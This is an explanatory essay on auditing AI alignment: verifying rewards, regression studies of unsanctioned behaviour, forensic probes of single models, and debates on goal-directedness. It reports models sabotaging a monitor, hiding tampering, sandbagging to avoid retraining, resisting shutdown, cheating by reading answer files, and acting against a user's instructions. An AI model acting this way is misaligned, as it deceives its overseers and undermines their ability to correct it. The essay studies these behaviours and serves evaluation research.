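In this grid, an agent is aligned exactly when w < 0 and 3w > g. Every other comparison between a good move and a bad one follows from these inequalities, so the auditor needs to ask only two questions: whether the agent prefers to go straight from the top right square to the goal or wait a turn first, and whether it prefers to go round the grey square or cross it. An agent that prefers going straight and going round passes, without the auditor learning its weights. An auditor who already has a posterior over the weights can compute the probability of alignment as the probability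 that both inequalities hold, without setting a distance threshold.

Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible with four kinds of question, if the agent always acts optimally for its reward and that reward is a weighted sum of k features that the auditor knows. In the table, d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the auditor can ask for | Answers needed | In the grid |
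|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 1 |
| The rewards of individual states | At most k | 2 |
| The values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 4 |
| Preferences between routes | Few, since random comparisons narrow the possibilities exponentially | 2 |

The proof guarantees that no misaligned agent passes the test, but an acceptable agent might fail it. If the specification rates two actions as equally good, the test requires the agent to prefer both to every worse action, even though an agent that always chose one of the two would do no harm.

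### When the auditor can only watch actions

If the auditor can only sample an agent's actions, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, because an agent that sometimes acts badly may happen to act well in every sample. In a small grid, the auditor could solve this problem by seeing the probability of every action in every state. But a language model usually gives some probability to a vast number of bad responses, so it would fail a test of exact alignment anyway, and only ε-alignment makes sense for it.

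Brown and colleagues tested three shortcuts for choosing the states in which to check an agent's action, using misaligned agents in random grid worlds. Choosing states where the best action is much better than the average one took the most questions, and larger grids required more even when the reward was no more complicated. Choosing states along the routes that would best teach the reward to a learner took fewer questions and was almost perfectly accurate. Choosing one state for each essential inequality took even fewer but let more misaligned agents pass. Questions about weights or preferences produced no errors.

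The researchers also built tests for a simulated car from preferences between pairs of drives, without writing down the reward. When a simulated person gave the preferences, the best tests were always right, and one needed only six questions. When the researchers gave their own preferences instead, accuracy peaked at 72 per cent. About half of the agents were meant to be aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50 per cent. The researchers had decided which agents were aligned by looking at one drive from each, a procedure they describe as unjustified.

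### Two designed environments

An auditor who can build environments and see the agent's complete policy in each one can use two tests to check alignment across an infinite family of environments. The auditor first rescales the specified reward so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. In every other state, the auditor gives the agent a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst otherwise.

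Suppose the specification values a state at 0.6, the discount rate is 0.9 and the auditor will accept a loss of ε = 1. Brown and colleagues prove that the loss stays within ε in every environment if the two rescaled rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in each state, which is 0.05 here. The auditor therefore sets α to 0.55 in one environment, where the agent should stay, and to 0.65 in another, where it should gamble. An agent that does both values the state between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment tests all the states at once, so two environments are enough for any number of states. Amin and Singh's procedure needs more environments as the number of states grows, because it has to find each value rather than check it.

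The proof does not cover an agent that values every state equally. Such an agent could by chance stay in one environment and gamble in the other, so the auditor has to rule it out separately.

### Which assumptions fail for a language model

A language model is not perfectly rational, so one wrong answer to a two-question test could be a slip. Repeating the questions helps with random errors but not systematic ones.

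The assumption of shared features is much harder to drop. Suppose the grid agent also gets 10 points for each turn on the top middle square, a feature missing from the auditor's list. It still prefers to go straight rather than wait on the top right square, and to go round the grey square rather than cross it, so it passes the test. It will then walk to the top middle square and stay there forever. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that a test may be useful even when the features match only roughly. This justifies trying such tests on language models, but the guarantee does not apply if the model's reward depends on a feature the auditor has left out.

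Auditors who ask a model about its rewards and preferences also have to assume that it answers truthfully. The model's statement about what it prefers is another output of the policy being audited, and a model that seeks approval has a reason to give the approved answer. If the developer has published the specification, the model may know what that answer is.

Finally, ε-alignment must hold in every state, which for a chatbot means every prompt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method is fast in the worst case. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no general method of checking exists.

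### When the specification is prose

All of these methods need a specified reward R, but documents such as the Model Spec are written in prose. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned one such document into a reward in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to convert Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 items that a judge can score, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The constitution does not supply the weights, so they had three open models rank responses with the constitution as a guide and, for each model, chose the weights that best predicted its rankings. They fitted weights for 89 items, because many of the others hardly ever came up in their prompts.

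The fitted reward turned out to encourage sycophancy, and the researchers then corrected the reward. An auditor who had used the uncorrected version as the specification could have found that a sycophantic model matched it closely and passed the model.

Some rules do not fit the form R(x, y). A model may agree with a user without being swayed by the user's opinion, so Gaebler and colleagues have the judge compare its response with new responses to the same prompt with that opinion removed. The score therefore depends on how the model behaves on several prompts, while EPIC and STARC compare rewards for individual moves.

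Researchers can measure the error in turning a prose description into a reward if they know the reward it describes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) described known rewards in prose and had a language model judge outcomes by the descriptions. In nearly all settings, the reward built from those judgements was closer to the original than one that a language model wrote directly. Researchers can't measure the error this way for a constitution, because it has no original reward to compare against.

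A rubric can also omit part of what the prose was meant to achieve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its baseline when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the responses overall. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

A specification written in prose may not single out one reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes that a constitution with the principles "be helpful" and "be harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, so the model acquires some weighting of the two during training. Individual rules can also be ambiguous. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of "minimize harm", which might cover only physical harm or also harm to feelings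 and reputations. In their tests on 5,000 scenarios, a panel of models judged more consistently when ambiguous rules were rewritten, and also when the models were told how to interpret them.

An auditor can keep several reasonable readings of a specification instead of choosing one. Suppose the grid's specification says only to avoid grey squares within reason. One reader sets the penalty for a grey square at 5 and another sets it at 2, while both set the penalty for a white square at 1. From the start, going round the grey square incurs a total penalty of 3, so the first reader wants the agent to go round and the second wants it to cross, and no agent can be exactly aligned with both. But from the top middle square, the agent can reach the goal through either one white square or one grey one, and both readers want it to take the white one. An agent that takes the grey one violates the specification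 on both readings. If the agent crosses the grey square only from the start, the auditor can report that it follows the second reading, and the developer has to say whether that was the intended one.

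## Changing the situation to find what drives behaviour

An auditor can find out what a model's behaviour depends on by changing part of a scenario and running it again, even if the auditor cannot recover the model's reward function. Suppose a coding agent has put a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent might have added the bug to escape monitoring, it might have misread its instructions, or it might make this kind of mistake in any long program. These explanations predict different results in two further experiments.

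| Explanation | The program monitors something else | The instructions are clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim | Far fewer bugs | About as many bugs |
| Misread instruction | About as many bugs | Far fewer bugs |
| Habit | About as many bugs | About as many bugs |

The rate of a behaviour is hard to interpret when it is measured in only one situation. If a model rarely interferes with its own shutdown, it may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may rarely interfere with anything people have set up. An auditor can separate these explanations by checking whether the model interferes more often when doing so would keep it running than when it would not.

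### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made such comparisons in *Propensity Inference*. They placed 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings and collected 628,653 samples. They counted unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. In one setting, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters email and can mark a warning about an escaping AI as spam. The researchers avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests a cause, which they wanted to investigate.

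They varied twelve factors. Six are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an AI that takes unsanctioned actions as a means to its own ends:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people around it want
- whether anyone is threatening to replace or restrict it
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its written reasoning is private

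The other six are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label that marks the model's reasoning. The researchers say the division is a judgement call.

The factors have between two and eight settings each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations for every work setting. Nobody could test them all, so the team drew each factor's setting at random, independently of the others, and fitted a logistic regression:

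P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here Fᵢ is the setting of factor i, cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of that setting, and b reflects how often the model generally misbehaves in that environment. The regression is Bayesian, with a normal prior centred on zero for each effect, and the results are posterior averages with 95 per cent intervals.

Effects in this formula add on the log-odds scale, so an odds ratio is the natural way to measure them. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If goal conflict has an odds ratio of 1.5, introducing a conflict multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by 1.5. A model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time has odds of 1/9. The conflict raises the odds to 1.5/9, which is a probability of 14.3 per cent. The same conflict raises a 50 per cent rate of misbehaviour to 60 per cent. If a goal instruction also has an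 odds ratio of 1.5, the two together multiply the odds by 2.25 and raise the first model's rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54 per cent. UK AISI's own summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, equates an odds ratio of 1.5 with a rate that is 1.5 times as high. This is nearly right for rare behaviour but wrong for common behaviour. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent has an odds ratio of 1.5, but the rate is only 1.2 times as high.

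### What the regression found

Goal instructions and goal conflict had the largest effects among the strategic factors, with odds ratios of roughly 1.5 that varied with the models' capability. When either had a clear effect on a given model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92 per cent of the time. Telling models to consult people when unsure, or to avoid doing things people would disapprove of, also had large effects in the direction of the instruction.

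The researchers compared the two groups of factors by how much each improved the regression's log-likelihood, a score for how well it predicts the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the score by 60, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 to a regression with no other factors and 50 to one that already includes the non-strategic factors. The average is 55 out of the total of 100, so the strategic share is 55 per cent. In the real data, the strategic share was slightly over half on average and between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data.

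This share is about half of what the regression explains, although UK AISI's summary describes it as about half of all changes in behaviour. For a few combinations of model and environment, the team repeated the same prompts 30 times to estimate how much of the variation any formula could predict. A regression that also included details specific to each environment explained about half of that predictable variation on average, and the twelve factors alone often explained much less. The share also depends on which factors the team chose and how often it varied them. For example, goal instructions were present in 89 per cent of samples, so they could explain less of the variation than if they had been present in half.

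If a model misbehaves to bring about some result, it should misbehave less when the action cannot succeed. In one scenario, a model could withhold an email, but the user was due to meet the recipient later that day anyway. Changes like this made surprisingly little difference, which the researchers interpret as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the behaviour. They add that the models may not have realised the action would be useless, because the clues were often subtle, while a goal conflict could be spelled out over several paragraphs.

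The researchers found no overall trend in how much strategic factors mattered as models became more capable. More capable models did seem more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of that effect came from one scenario, in which a user tells the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it 53 per cent of the time. In its reasoning, the model often weighed the user's request against the company's interests and ended by asking the user a question, which could be good judgement. In another environment, many models approved deploying an AI that had cheated, often because they had not read all the transcripts that showed the cheating.

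When the team left out the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, and the strategic share fell. The results for the less capable half hardly changed. UK AISI concludes in its summary that the findings support interpreting earlier cases of misbehaviour as partly genuine misalignment. In the paper itself, the team is more cautious and acknowledges that the results are not direct evidence about the models' aims. This caution seems right, given how much the results for the more capable models depend on contestable scenarios.

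### Circular analysis

The models usually did nothing wrong in the first versions of these scenarios, so the researchers rewrote the scenarios until some misbehaviour appeared. This is common in misalignment research, but it can lead to false conclusions about causes through circular analysis, in which researchers tune a scenario to produce a behaviour and then study the result as though it were a fair sample.

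For example, suppose that threatening a model makes no difference on average, but the exact wording of a scenario can raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour. Researchers try 20 wordings, all of which include a threat. The average rate is 2 per cent, and they keep the wording with the highest rate, 12 per cent. When they delete the threat, they also change the wording they selected, so the rate will probably be closer to 2 per cent. The researchers may then wrongly conclude that the model was protecting itself.

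As precautions, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of the twelve factors, rather than only on the combination most likely to cause trouble, and looked for changes that raised the average rate. They chose the models for these tests at random. They also registered their main analyses in advance, which limits the freedom to choose a flattering one afterwards.

The precautions reduce the bias but do not eliminate it. The random draws favoured settings that the researchers expected to cause misbehaviour, such as goal conflict, which appeared in 75 per cent of samples. The rewriting was therefore tuned more to those settings, which could inflate their effects. This probably does not fully explain the results, because the draws also favoured scenarios in which the unsanctioned action would work, and that factor had little effect. Even a fair comparison would only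 describe scenarios that people had rewritten to provoke misbehaviour, and the effects could differ in ordinary use.

### Forming hypotheses from a model's reasoning

A large regression gives average effects but does not explain any particular incident. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigate single behaviours in depth. They call this model incrimination (model forensics in a later version of their post), although it can also clear a model of suspicion. They first read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for possible motives. They then change the prompt or the environment in ways that should alter the behaviour if a given motive is responsible.

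In the researchers' most detailed case, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had to improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client was a Myanmar government agency that used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model blew the whistle in 65 per cent of runs by mentioning the problem in the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something unremarkable.

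Kimi's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, harm to investors and the lack of human supervision. The researchers tested these motives separately. Changing the surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles, which removed most of the ethical problem, lowered the rate from 65 to 35 per cent. Stating that investors faced no risk lowered it to 54 per cent, adding an assurance that the business was legal lowered it to 56 per cent, and deleting a sentence saying the workflow was automated and rarely checked lowered it to 51 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several of these reasons together.

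Singh and colleagues conclude that ethical concern was the main motive, but changing the email's recipient had an even larger effect. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. A motive to expose abuse would not alone easily explain why Kimi told a reporter less often than an investor. The researchers suggest that Kimi mainly warns people who are about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts. The ethical problem may give Kimi a reason to disclose the facts, with the recipient's stake determining whether it does.

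In another case, DeepSeek R1 took a simple mathematics test and found a note from "a previous instance" of itself, which had made the questions easy so that the developers would not use the model in weapons. When R1 then had to report on a form whether anything was suspicious, it concealed the tampering 46.9 per cent of the time. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent, a much larger drop than in the other models tested. The weapons were the same in both versions, so opposition to weapons cannot explain the difference.

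R1 questioned the note in its reasoning about equally often in both versions, which is evidence against the explanation that it found a note from itself more believable. The researchers' preferred explanation is that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. This tendency was fragile, as R1 concealed the tampering much less often when they deleted the note's appeal for understanding or replaced it with advice to make an independent decision.

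### Effects that appear only in combination

Changing the company's location in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden lowered whistleblowing only from 65 to 59 per cent. The researchers then removed the main ethical and legal reasons for disclosure and repeated the change, with and without a sentence revealing that the company's investor materials had concealed the client's identity.

| Whistleblowing rate | Concealment mentioned | Concealment not mentioned |
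|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sentence about concealment made no real difference in the Myanmar version but nearly ended the whistleblowing in the Swedish version. Apparently either the Myanmar setting or the concealment was enough to keep some whistleblowing going, so testing each one while the other was present made it look unimportant.

A regression that only adds effects cannot represent this pattern. From the other three figures in the table, it would predict a rate of about 14 per cent for Sweden without the concealment, but the observed rate was 3 per cent. To fit all four, it would need an interaction term, an extra effect that applies only when two settings occur together. The regression in *Propensity Inference* has no such terms. Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether a few factors changed the influence of an action's chance of success,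 found nothing significant and did not investigate interactions further. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and to average out across models and environments.

That expectation is reasonable for averages but was wrong for Kimi's emails, where the interaction was larger than either effect alone. An auditor trying to explain one model's behaviour should therefore test changes in combination. The random design of *Propensity Inference* suits this better than changing one thing at a time from a fixed starting point, because it includes many cases where other possible causes are absent. The team has published its transcripts, so others could look for interactions in them, although estimates for rare combinations would be imprecise.

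### Was o3 confused?

The most contested case is sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. A model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document stating that if it scores above 50 per cent, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5 per cent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6 per cent. The behaviour looks like self-preservation, and inability does not explain it in R1, which almost never scored below the threshold when the document attached the same consequences to a low score.

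R1's reasoning suggested another explanation, because it repeatedly raised the possibility that the user wanted the model to fail. The prompt began by telling the model that the user wanted to see whether it could be deployed, and the document implied that only a low score would lead to deployment. Singh and colleagues designed two sets of changes to remove this confusion without telling the model to do its best. One deleted the opening about deployment, made the document longer and labelled the consequences as a comment for developers. The other moved the consequences to a log of past edits, with a note explaining that they still applied but that the model was not supposed to see them. Such changes reduced sandbagging to 4.2 per cent in R1 and to zero in o3. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models, though they were less confident about o3 because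 its full reasoning was not available.

In the comments on *Why did my model do that*, Bronson Schoen argued that a model merely confused about whether to fail should have failed regardless of the consequences of a high score. Schoen had led an earlier study of sandbagging in o3, in which researchers varied those consequences. o3 sandbagged when a high score would lead to retraining or not being deployed, but not when the consequences were unrelated to either. The researchers concluded that o3 sandbagged at least partly to avoid losing its deployment or its abilities.

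One of the post's authors replied that confusion could produce the same pattern. If a prompt opens by discussing deployment, only a consequence for deployment gives the model a reason to think that the user wants a low score. The author asked for the same comparison without that opening, and Schoen provided it from earlier experiments with 200 samples per condition. With many openings that did not mention deployment, o3 still sandbagged significantly when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when the consequences were unrelated. The author agreed that this answered the objection and regretted the wording of the post's conclusion.

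Schoen still thought the edits that had eliminated sandbagging were not evidence of anything, because some combination of edits could probably remove almost any misbehaviour, even from a model trained to sandbag. The author replied that the edits specifically targeted confusion. The author also said that the team had developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment, so it had not searched for a combination that worked.

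That is a good defence against the charge of searching, but the edits themselves have a problem. The note in the log implies that the developers do not want the threshold to affect the test. A model that would like to be deployed, but cares more about what its developers want, might stop sandbagging when it reads this. A sandbagging rate of zero is therefore much stronger evidence against a strong desire for deployment than against a mild one. Schoen claims only that deployment explains some of o3's sandbagging, and the comparison of consequences supports this. The case for confusion in R1 is stronger because its reasoning is visible, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on R1, which the post's author agreed would be worth doing.

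Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a task and warned them partway through that their machine would shut down. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its researchers tried increasingly explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, the last of which took priority over every other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt than when it came from the user. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for resistance that persists after the clearest instruction. The resistance is also weak evidence that the models value survival for its own sake, because they were trying to finish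 a task they had been given.

### What an edit to a prompt changes

An experimenter controls the words of a prompt, but a hypothesis about motives concerns how the model interprets them. In the arithmetic test, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability accurately. R1 still sandbagged about 35 per cent of the time. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the sentence but then gave more weight to the document about deployment. From the rate alone, the researchers might have concluded that clear instructions did not help and that R1 was protecting itself.

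An edit can also introduce a new cause while removing an old one. In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking, a sister model of Kimi K2.5, had 15 guesses to find a secret number, with hints that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. It cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs by opening the file that contained the answer. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment reduced cheating to 56.5 per cent. But the model also became more likely to treat the task as a hacking puzzle, in which finding the file would be the intended solution. The drop may therefore understate how much presenting the task as a serious assessment had encouraged cheating.

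The researchers checked the vehicle edit in the funding email by asking Kimi K2.5 to justify its changes to the text. Mentions of human rights disappeared, but 26 per cent of the justifications still gave ethical reasons, down from 84 per cent. The edit had not removed all ethical concern, so some of the remaining 35 per cent of whistleblowing may have had an ethical motive.

The factors in *Propensity Inference* have the same weakness. Adding a goal conflict means adding several messages about a disputed change of strategy. UK AISI acknowledges that this could increase misbehaviour either because the model pursues its own goal against people's wishes or because the messages draw its attention to an opportunity. An auditor could test this by writing conflicts of the same length that are unrelated to the available action. More generally, Singh and colleagues recommend changing the same variable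 in several ways and checking in the model's reasoning that each change had the intended effect.

### Agreement between methods

Nobody knows the true motives in these cases, so *Model Incrimination* (2026), a paper based on this work, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods could all be wrong for the same reason, as with the ten tests that shared a blind spot.

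Kimi K2.5's explanations of its behaviour only partly matched the experiments. It mentioned investors and the law more often than ethics, although removing the ethical problem had a larger effect than addressing either. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments. In 70 runs where it had warned investors, they asked whether it had wanted to protect the investors or to hold the company accountable, and it chose protection every time. But 70 identical answers from one model to one question are much weaker evidence than 70 separate experiments. The experiments that changed the recipient are more persuasive because they measure what the model does.

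A model's account of its behaviour can also depend on how someone asks for it. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated at the number game, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 runs. It never called the solution legitimate when the researchers showed it the same kind of transcript and asked about it as an outside observer.

For R1, the team tested whether the written reasoning affected the outcome. They regenerated the reasoning while rejecting any sentence about the identity of the note's author, and concealment fell from 46.9 to 33 per cent. This supports the consistency explanation better than reading the reasoning alone. But the fall was only about a third as large as the one seen when an employee wrote the note. Much of the effect of who wrote the note may therefore not depend on those sentences.

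Predicting new results is a harder test of an explanation than agreement, because the predictions can be wrong. Singh and colleagues propose using what they learn from some versions of a scenario to predict behaviour in others. They say they would have little confidence in such predictions for DeepSeek V3.2, because whether it concealed the tampering depended on particular combinations of who had done it and why. Anthropic uses a similar test for its automated investigations, in which a language model proposes causes for a behaviour and tries out edits. Anthropic evaluates only claims about whether a specific edit will change the behaviour, and does not treat the written explanations as ground truth.

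Correct predictions about edits would not show how often investigators using the method mistake a bad motive for a harmless one. A reader who had discussed the post with Claude Opus 4.6 included the model's notes in a comment. According to the notes, every investigation had ended in a less alarming explanation than the behaviour first suggested, which leaves open whether the tools can detect scheming or only produce harmless explanations for it. This is a practical concern because, in the o3 dispute, the post's experiments missed evidence that Schoen's comparison revealed. To measure the error rate, investigators would need to test the method on models whose motives someone else already knew.

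## Whether a language model has an objective to find

Methods that infer a model's goal from its behaviour usually assume that the model has a goal and keeps it from one prompt to the next. Even a perfect fit does not test this assumption, as the log-ratio construction showed. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as a goal.

### Two accounts of goals

On the instrumental view, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps predict what it does. A chess program wants to protect its queen if that description predicts its moves. Defining a learned objective as the aim that best explains and predicts behaviour follows this view.

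On the mechanistic view, a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour, so two models that would act alike in every situation could still have different goals. On the instrumental view, they would have the same goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it is hard to understand an AI system without understanding its goals and its models of the world, which correspond to a person's desires and beliefs.

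### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The method takes a candidate goal and predicts how agents at different skill levels would pursue it, assuming they otherwise act as randomly as possible. It then finds the skill level that best predicts the observed actions. The score is how much better this prediction is than random guessing.

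Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the score measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident.

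The score depends on which outcomes the auditor considers. If the goal can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the auditor leaves out the outcome that the agent is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a high score shows that behaviour approximately maximises some objective, but not that a particular objective is the agent's own.

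An agent can also score badly because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy ruler and stacks two of them to make the tallest tower it can. Its goal-directedness is 0.75 if random towers average 15 cm, its measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The researchers estimated each model's skill by testing it on measurement alone. All the models, from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The models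 ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score captures a fairly general trait. But the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt, and a model trained to be brief might stop measuring early for that reason.

### The case that goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections to behavioural measures is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want to get that piece, get any cheese, end its hunger, or keep the cheese from another mouse. Adding a condition to any of these goals gives a new goal that may fit the same behaviour.

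They also object that these measures treat the agent's surroundings as passive. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects. The number of steps needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Language models deal with people and other models all the time, so this is a serious limitation.

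Goals are also hard to find by looking inside a system, because different systems, and different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system, as when a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow is looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on real mice that found brain activity tracking progress through a task, which suggests that an animal need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could identify a network's task from its weights no better than chance.

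The experiment is the weakest part of their case because separately trained networks can store the same function in very different arrangements of weights. The classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an auditor could find a goal in the activity of a single network.

The problem of detail matters less if the auditor only needs to predict behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but their belief that it is at home still predicts that they will need help with the door. Similarly, an auditor only needs to know whether the mouse wants a particular cheese if the mouse will encounter other cheeses, and can find out by offering it some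 of those.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Their argument is strong against the verdict that a model's one true goal is approval, but much weaker against the verdict that approval predicts the model's answers in certain settings better than helpfulness does. An auditor often needs only the second verdict. Neither reply solves the problem of agents that influence each other. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations to address that problem, though they concede that the way people use models may change.

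### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both accounts on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model received a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes. The researchers counted how often the model's moves matched those of an optimal policy.

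The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so its success did not depend on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, but an auditor who saw only those runs might conclude that its objective was to collect keys.

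The team examined what the model represented internally by training small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The best probes were right about 70 per cent of the time. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were poor at locating walls. After the model had written out its reasoning, probes decoded the map less accurately but predicted the next move better, with accuracy rising from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

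The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded maps and found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement could be chance, since some wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map whether or not the model uses it. Averaged over the grid sizes, the model's moves were optimal 87 per cent of the time on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one, so the model's supposed beliefs about the grid predicted its moves less well than the real grid did. The researchers attribute this to the decoded map forcing a blurred position into a single square.

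An intervention also failed to show that the model used the map to choose its moves. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change what the model did. Its moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain other positions. The probes therefore found information about the goal, but not necessarily in a form the model used. The prompt also contained the goal, which makes this test much easier than finding an objective that training instilled.

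### What the ape-language studies got wrong

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest sequence, 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. The apes might have learned only that making many signs brought treats.

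Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, has repeated these mistakes. They first object to its reliance on anecdotes. One often-repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test designed to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

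Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing controls. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they could have been bad moves. In many experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish some problems and to let itself be shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. Nobody would treat wavering between the desserts as evidence of a threat to humanity. The comparison is a good reason to run a harmless version of the experiment as a control, but wavering is still more dangerous when it concerns shutdown.

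Their objection to words such as "pretend" and "want" is about whose goals the experiments reveal. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and the performance does not predict what the actor will do offstage. A language model can also play many characters, but some may matter more than others. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a theory in which later training preserves the model's range of characters but makes the helpful assistant its usual one. If that is right, an audit of the assistant could predict the model's behavior in most ordinary use, but might miss what it does when a prompt brings out another character.

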